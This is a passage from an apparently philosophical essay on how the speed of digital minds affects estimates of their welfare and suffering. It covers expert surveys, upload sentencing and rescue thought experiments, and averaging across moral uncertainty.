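To get the mindedness score, Shiller rates a system from 1 to 3 on each of the five traits, adds the ratings, squares the sum and divides by 225, so the highest possible score is 1. Speed is not one of the traits, so it affects the estimate only through the subjective hours.

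Shiller assumes human speed for most of these hours, seeing no obvious reason for a virtual friend to have much more subjective time in a conversation than the person it is talking to. A robot pet is also assumed to run at human speed, for three hours a day, with its household leaving it paused the rest of the time. But virtual researchers get ten subjective years per calendar year, because Shiller expects them to work continuously and run faster than people.

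We can calculate the weight of one mind of each kind, then repeat the calculation with the researcher slowed to human speed. A "simulant" is a mind that lives in a simulated world.

| Kind of mind | Subjective hours per year | Mindedness | Weight | Weight at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual friend | 312 | 0.87 | 271 | 271 |
| Robot pet | 1,095 | 0.87 | 953 | 953 |
| Virtual employee | 8,760 | 0.36 | 3,154 | 3,154 |
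| Simulant | 8,760 | 0.87 | 7,621 | 7,621 |
| Virtual researcher | 87,600 | 0.36 | 31,536 | 3,154 |

One researcher has about four times the weight of a simulant when speed is included, but less than half when it is not. Without speed, the researcher has the same weight as an employee.

This affects the total because researchers are among the largest groups in Shiller's weighted charts when the charts use means. If researchers made up half of a weighted total, removing their speed would cut the total by 45% and leave them with about 9% of it. If they made up a tenth, the total would fall by only 9%.

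The last column is the right one on the objective-time view. On the subjective-time view, we should keep the factor of ten only if the number of researchers already accounts for their speed. Suppose companies want 1,000 researcher-years of work each year. 100 researchers working at ten times human speed could do it. Someone who assumed 1,000 researchers and then multiplied by ten would get 10,000 subjective years of work, ten times what the companies wanted. Shiller makes the related point that companies would need fewer virtual employees if those employees were more efficient than people, although low costs might lead companies to buy more work.

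The factor of ten is a guess, and much lower than the thousands that Shulman and Bostrom expect. At r = 1,000, one researcher would have as much weight as about 11,600 virtual friends, so the speed we choose for a single kind of mind could determine what the weighted charts look like.

The weights combine how long a mind is active with how mind-like it seems. They don't measure suffering, so a digital researcher that enjoys its work would get the same weight as one in constant pain.

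### Whether demand or computing power sets the limit

Shiller compares the two methods and concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. People need only so many digital friends and tutors, and most of these would be idle most of the time. In the moderate scenario, 0.1% of the world's computing power in 2050 could support hundreds of billions of minds if they were mostly inactive. If computing power did run short, high demand would encourage companies to build more chips and use existing ones better.

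On the subjective-time view, speed doesn't change total suffering when computing power limits how many minds can run, because speeding up one mind means running fewer others. But if demand limits the number of minds, there may be spare computing power, and an owner can speed up one mind without shutting down another.

Whether an owner has a reason to run a digital mind faster depends on the mind's role. Someone who wants to talk to a digital friend for an hour can't use a thousand subjective hours of friendship, unless the friend spends them thinking about each reply. A company racing to develop a new drug might pay for a thousand times more research in the same week. Shiller thinks that research could absorb practically unlimited computing power, so computing power is most likely to become a limit there.

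The roles that benefit most from speed may also be the least likely to involve minds. Shiller gives virtual researchers a mindedness score of only 0.36, because good research might not require a stable personality or personal goals. Companies might do better with specialized tools, and they would have a reason to make their products seem less like people, since customers might otherwise see the products as slaves.

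### Speed as one of several routes

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to greater welfare for digital minds, but don't estimate how many such minds there will be. Three of the routes are fast copying, low living costs and subjective speed. Digital minds might also spend more of their time in pleasant states, feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, or have desires that are very strong or very easy to satisfy. The remaining two routes are achieving more of whatever makes a life go well, such as knowledge and friendship, and having a larger mind.

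They argue that with so many routes, at least one will probably work, whichever theory of welfare is correct. If we decide that speed adds nothing, eight routes are left, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Running a mind faster adds subjective time roughly in proportion to the cost, but nobody knows how welfare grows with the cost of making a mind larger. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly than cost, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, while if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. They think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most.

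By the same kind of argument, digital suffering could exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth if digital minds become cheap and very numerous, if a smaller number of fast minds have far more experiences of pain in the same time, or if some digital minds can suffer in worse ways than any animal. Rejecting the subjective-time view in favour of the objective-time view removes only the argument from speed. Huge numbers of slow minds, or minds capable of much more intense pain, would still be a reason to worry.

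### What the experts forecast

Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. The 67 participants included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

This survey defines a digital mind as a computer system that can have conscious experiences. Participants considered only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, and assumed that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how many years after its creation all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of people.

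| Number of people matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer.

These estimates are not forecasts of suffering, because a population with an enormous capacity for welfare could be happy. When Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be good or bad overall, the experts disagreed but leaned slightly towards good.

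The survey gave participants several shared assumptions, but none about speed, and they handled it in different ways in their written answers. One reason they gave for expecting rapid growth was that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a person in the same objective time. They also raised the possibility that welfare depends on objective duration, so that speed wouldn't increase a mind's capacity. One calculation left speed out, multiplying a trillion minds by the brain's 10^15 operations per second to get 10^27, the computing power needed to run them all at human speed. The medians combine all these approaches, so dividing them by a speedup wouldn't show what the experts would have estimated without one.

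Participants also noticed that "collective welfare capacity" could mean capacity at a given time or the total accumulated by then. Caviola and Saad's question included the words "at a given time", but the answer can still depend on speed, because "a given time" could be an instant or a short period. Suppose a million digital minds can suffer as intensely as people and all run at r = 1,000. At any instant, they can suffer as much as a million people, but over the next minute, on the subjective-time view, they can suffer as much as a billion people. If we add up capacity since the first digital mind, the total keeps growing even if no new minds appear, and it grows a thousand times faster because of their speed.

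Each threshold in the survey is 1,000 times the one before it. An expert who assumed r = 1,000 and predicted that digital minds would match a billion people after five years would expect them to match only a million by then if speed didn't count. Some of the experts' reasoning relied on estimates that, each year, the computing power used to train AI grows 4.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give almost 14-fold growth. If welfare capacity grew at that rate, it would increase a thousandfold in about 2.6 years, so leaving out speed would delay each threshold by about that long. On any particular date, though, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 1,000.

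In a separate question, Caviola and Saad asked about "super-beneficiaries", which they define as beings whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. Unlike Shulman and Bostrom's definition, theirs doesn't depend on the resources needed to run a mind, so speed alone could make a digital mind a super-beneficiary.

Participants estimated what share of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times human capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the mean 23.1%, but the most common answer was zero.

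Some participants thought that building such minds would take breakthroughs that were unlikely so soon. Others expected companies to prefer many smaller, cheaper systems. A third reason was that capacity for welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, so a much more intelligent mind might notice finer differences between its experiences without being able to suffer much more. Some also doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything.

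The third reason is weaker when the extra computing power goes into speed. Making a mind larger or more intelligent may barely change its pains, but running the same mind twice as fast gives it twice the subjective time per clock second. On the subjective-time view, if we measure capacity per clock second, any mind that feels as intensely as a person and runs more than 1,000 times faster is a super-beneficiary. The experts who answered zero may have doubted that such speeds would arrive within ten years, doubted that speed increases welfare, or considered only how intense a single moment can be. Caviola and Saad list faster experience among the reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries, but they didn't ask participants to estimate its effect separately.

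## Choosing and estimating while the question is open

A judge, rescuer or engineer dealing with a fast upload might have to act before anyone has settled how to measure its pain. Some choices are easy because one option is at least as good as the others on both the subjective-time and objective-time views. When the views conflict, the choice depends on how likely we think each one is.

### Sentencing a fast upload

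Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an upload sentenced to four years in prison should serve four objective years (4,000 subjective years at r = 1,000) or four subjective years (about a day and a half by the clock).

If the aim is to make the upload suffer as much as a human prisoner in similar conditions, the upload should serve the day and a half on the subjective-time view and all four calendar years on the objective-time view.

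In the 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache describes a more extreme case. A state uploads a convict's mind and runs it a million times faster than normal, so the convict serves a 1,000-year sentence in under nine hours. A few more hours would allow several hundred subjective years of rehabilitation. Roache notes that this would cost taxpayers far less than keeping someone alive in prison for 1,000 years, but she doubts that we will ever know enough about personal identity to use uploading as a punishment. In her 2014 follow-up, *The future of punishment*, she explains that she doesn't endorse any of these methods and discusses them because of the questions they raise.

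The case is hard for the objective-time view, which implies that 1,000 years of hard labour at this speed involves no more misery than a bad day at work that is equally unpleasant from moment to moment. A defender could point to harms of prison that don't depend on how it feels, but most of these, such as missing a child's early years, depend on calendar time and would be small for a convict who is back by evening.

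Courts also have aims besides making offenders suffer. Protecting the public from a dangerous upload for four years means confining it for four calendar years, however fast it runs. Rehabilitation probably depends more on subjective time, since the upload has to think, learn and change. Roache argues that if we care only about such effects, we need only evidence about which punishments work. Which measure of time we use matters most to retributivists, who think a punishment should deprive the offender in proportion to the crime.

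More subjective time in prison isn't always a harsher punishment, either. Roache points out that many death row prisoners in the United States ask for life sentences instead, which suggests they prefer a long time in prison to a short one that ends in execution. If an upload's life in prison is worth living overall, 4,000 subjective years of it could be a benefit.

A court that controls the hardware could avoid the problem by running the upload at r = 1 during its sentence. A four-year sentence would then last four years by either measure. However, an upload used to living at r = 1,000 would miss almost 4,000 subjective years that it could otherwise have had, and it might regard this as the worst part of the sentence.

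### Whose pain to relieve first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast mind's pain than a human's. Suppose an upload at r = 1,000 and a person are in equally intense pain, and a rescuer can help one now and the other a minute later. If the upload has to wait, it goes through another 16 hours and 40 minutes of pain in subjective time. The subjective-time view therefore favors helping the upload first, while on the objective-time view a minute's delay is equally bad for both, so the order doesn't matter. The rescuer can help the upload first without deciding which view is correct.

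The views conflict if the alternative is to help two people first. By objective time, delaying the two people is twice as bad as delaying the upload, but by subjective time, delaying the upload is 500 times as bad as delaying both people.

These comparisons assume that both pains will continue until the rescuer arrives. If each pain instead stops by itself after one subjective hour, the upload's lasts 3.6 seconds by the clock. A rescuer who needs a minute to reach either one is too late for the upload and should go to the person.

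### Speeding up or slowing down a painful process

Suppose an upload has ten subjective hours of pain ahead, at an intensity of 5, and an engineer can change its speed but can't remove the pain. If the process is certain to finish, speed makes no difference on the subjective-time view, as Tomasik and Stafforini argued. On the objective-time view, running the process ten times faster makes the pain a tenth as bad, and slowing the process makes the pain worse.

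The engineer should therefore run it as fast as possible, since this can't make things worse on either view. But the advice can change if someone might stop the process early. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a colleague finds a way to end the pain after one clock hour.

| Speed | Runs to its end: subjective sum | Runs to its end: objective sum | Stopped after an hour: subjective sum | Stopped after an hour: objective sum |
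| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1/10 | 50 | 500 | 0.5 | 5 |
| r = 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| r = 10 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| r = 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.05 |

(The sums multiply intensity by hours.)

If help is an hour away, slowing the upload from r = 1 to r = 1/10 prevents nine-tenths of the remaining subjective pain without adding to the objective sum, because the upload would have been in pain for the whole hour anyway. Running it at r = 1,000 instead fits all ten subjective hours into 36 seconds. Of the four options, this one involves the least objective time in pain but ties for the most subjective time.

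An engineer could also change speed partway through. Suppose a program contains an hour of pain at intensity 5 and then an hour of pleasure at intensity 3. At r = 1, the pain outweighs the pleasure by 2. If the engineer runs the pain at r = 10 and the pleasure at r = 1, the objective sum becomes 3 − 0.5, so the pleasure outweighs the pain by 2.5. On the subjective-time view, nothing has improved. It is hard to believe that changing a processor's speed could turn a bad life into a good one while every event in it stayed the same. But an engineer who was unsure which view is right could still make the change, since it wouldn't make the life worse on either view.

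### Pausing

Pausing a mind differs in kind from slowing it, because a slowed mind still goes through its pain while a paused one goes through no steps. A paused mind probably feels nothing, and if so, pausing adds no suffering on either view.

In the example where help is an hour away, the engineer should pause the upload immediately and restart it once the colleague can end the pain, which makes both sums zero. Even if the pain continued during the pause, the objective sum for the hour would be 5, no worse than slowing the upload to r = 1/10. The risk is larger if nobody knows when help will come, because if paused minds do feel pain, it could last for centuries.

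Pausing can also replace slowing when a mind has to keep pace with the outside world. An engineer could run an upload at r = 10 for six minutes of every hour, for an average of r = 1. Over ten hours, it would be in pain for one hour by the clock, compared with ten if it ran continuously at r = 1. Its subjective time would be the same either way.

But unless someone finds a remedy during the pause, the upload still has all ten hours of pain ahead of it when it restarts, and never restarting it may amount to killing it.

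### Carrying doubt into an estimate

When the views conflict, we can try weighting each by how likely we think it is. Let p be our credence in the subjective-time view, meaning the probability we give to its being correct, and give the rest to the objective-time view. For a clock second of an upload's pain, compared with a person's, the two views give multipliers of r and 1, so

expected multiplier = p · r + (1 − p)

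With p = 0.1 and r = 1,000,000, the multiplier is about 100,000, even though we think the subjective-time view is probably wrong. For comparison, the table includes r = 2.4, because a pied flycatcher's mind would run about 2.4 times as fast as ours if flicker-fusion rates measured speed.

| Credence p | r = 2.4 | r = 1,000 | r = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 100.9 | 100,001 |
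| 0.5 | 1.7 | 500.5 | 500,001 |
| 0.7 | 1.98 | 700.3 | 700,000 |

If p = 0.1, a rescuer would relieve one upload at r = 1,000 before 100 people, but not before 101. The multiplier for r = 1,000,000 falls to 2 only if we think the subjective-time view has about a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

Doubt therefore reduces the estimate less than we might expect. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen concludes that we should give significantly less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds. His credence of 10 to 30% and Schukraft's of 70% are about animals, and they also cover whether animals' rates of experience differ at all. But if we use them as values of p, lowering p from 70% to 10% reduces the multiplier only about sevenfold at high speeds. With p at 10% and r = 1,000, a clock second of the upload's pain still counts about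 100 times as much as a person's.

We may also be unsure about r. If we give a 90% chance to r = 1,000 and a 10% chance to r = 1,000,000, the average is 100,900, and almost all of it comes from the less likely speed. With p = 0.5, the expected multiplier is about 50,000. (This assumes that finding out how fast digital minds can run wouldn't change our minds about which view is correct.)

The formula also leaves out the no-measure view, which gives no multiplier to average. Someone with 40% credence in each of the other two views and 20% in this one could ignore the 20% and use p = 0.5, but the result would estimate how bad the pain is assuming that pains have amounts.

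### The same doubt with computing power fixed

All these multipliers are for one mind. If computing power is fixed, speeding minds up leaves the subjective total unchanged and divides the objective total by r, provided that slow minds run continuously instead of taking turns. Compared with running the same hardware at ordinary speed,

expected total = p + (1 − p) / r

This is at most 1, so doubt about the subjective-time view can only lower the total. For example, if p = 0.5, then 1,000 minds in pain at r = 1,000 have an expected total about half that of the million ordinary-speed minds the same hardware could run.

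| p = 0.5, r = 1,000 | Subjective-time view | Objective-time view | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mind, compared with the same mind at r = 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |
| Fixed computing power, compared with minds at r = 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

With p = 0.1 and r = 1,000,000, one mind's expected suffering is 100,000 times what it would be at ordinary speed, while the expected total for fixed hardware is about a tenth. A forecaster who used the single-mind multiplier for a data centre running at full capacity would overestimate its expected suffering by a factor of a million. Working out what limits the number of minds can therefore matter far more than choosing between a credence of 10% and one of 70%.

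### Whether the two views share a scale

We need a common unit to average the two views. So far, we have counted a clock second of a person's pain as 1 on both views. If we instead count a clock second of the upload's pain as 1 on both, the same credences give a very different answer.

| p = 0.5, r = 1,000 | Person's second | Upload's second | Upload's second compared with person's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
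| Person's second fixed at 1 | 1 | 500.5 | 500.5 times as bad |
| Upload's second fixed at 1 | 0.5005 | 1 | About twice as bad |

Tomasik, in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, illustrates the same difficulty with a choice between helping one human and helping two elephants. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and that we give equal credence to counting all individuals equally and to weighting them by neuron count. Helping the elephants is then worth 1.25 times as much on average if we fix the value of helping the human, but helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much on average if we fix the value of helping the elephants. The name comes from a puzzle in which similar reasoning seems to favour swapping one envelope of money for another, whichever you hold.

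Tomasik thinks we can average over factual uncertainties, such as how much activity an elephant's pleasure centres have, because we apply a single standard of value throughout. But he argues that there is no natural way to convert one moral view's values into another's. We could multiply all of one view's values by 1,000 without changing what it recommends, and that view would then dominate the average.

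Some of our doubt about speed concerns facts, such as whether there are gaps between conscious moments. But two people could agree on everything that happens in a fast upload and still disagree about how bad its pain is, so Tomasik's objection applies to much of the doubt that p represents.

St. Jules, the commenter who worried about using capacity for welfare as a moral weight, proposes holding the value of human experience fixed in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). He argues that we know from our own case how bad suffering is, and we ask whether other beings have something similar. Shiller defends a similar method for comparing animals in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). He compares putting two theories on one scale with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which requires knowing two points where the scales match. For welfare,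 the points could be zero for not existing as a being with welfare and one for a human's capacity for welfare.

The subjective-time and objective-time views are easier to compare with each other than most moral views are. Both count the absence of pain as zero, measure intensity in the same way, and agree about every pain a person has ever felt, because people have r = 1. Shiller thinks we can compare moral theories if they are similar enough, and it would be hard to find two more similar than these. This is a good reason to prefer the figure of 500.5.

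It isn't conclusive, though. An upload that has always run at r = 1,000 could follow St. Jules's advice and use its own pain as the unit. It would then count a clock second of its own pain as only about twice as bad as a person's, while we would count it as 500 times as bad. St. Jules discusses a similar disagreement between humans and aliens, and considers it acceptable because each side has direct access only to its own experiences. That answer is less convincing here, because an upload copied from a person could feel exactly what the person feels.

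Shiller also warns against simply extending the method to non-biological systems. The method relies on clues such as behaviour, which may be weaker evidence in beings very unlike us. This matters less for a faithful copy of a human brain than for a digital mind of a different design, whose r might be undefined.

### When an unlikely view decides everything

Even if we agree on a scale, we might not want an unlikely view to settle a question just because the stakes would be huge if it were true. St. Jules considers the possibility that a brain contains many overlapping conscious systems, and that their number rises steeply with the number of neurons. Giving this even a small probability could make a single whale matter more than all living humans. He finds it "far too fanatical" to set priorities this way.

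The same thing can happen with speed. Someone might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to the view that a fast mind's suffering should be multiplied by r squared, because speed also raises the mind's moral status. At r = 1,000,000, this possibility alone adds a billion to the expected multiplier, which is 1,000 times the multiplier if the subjective-time view were certain. An even less likely view with a still steeper multiplier could outweigh that one.

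The objection is weaker against the subjective-time view itself, because a 10% chance is not tiny and people routinely take precautions against less likely disasters. The objection becomes much stronger if p is one in 100,000, which would still give a multiplier of about 11 at r = 1,000,000.

If we avoided the problem by following whichever view we find most likely, the multiplier at r = 1,000 would jump from 1 to 1,000 as p rose from 49% to 51%. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that this rule can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory we give any credence to. He argues that other methods that avoid comparing value across theories have the same flaw, including one that rescales the theories' values to have the same spread.

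Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has a faction, and the factions bargain over resources. Suppose a charity can use each grant to relieve either 1,000 people or one upload at r = 1,000,000, for the same clock time. With p = 0.1, maximizing expected value would send every grant to uploads, and following the likelier view would send every grant to people. A parliament might give 10% of the money to uploads and 90% to people.

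The factions could also trade. The subjective-time faction could support speeding up painful processes that are certain to run to their end, in return for a larger share of the grants. The speedup matters a great deal on the objective-time view and does no harm on the subjective-time view.
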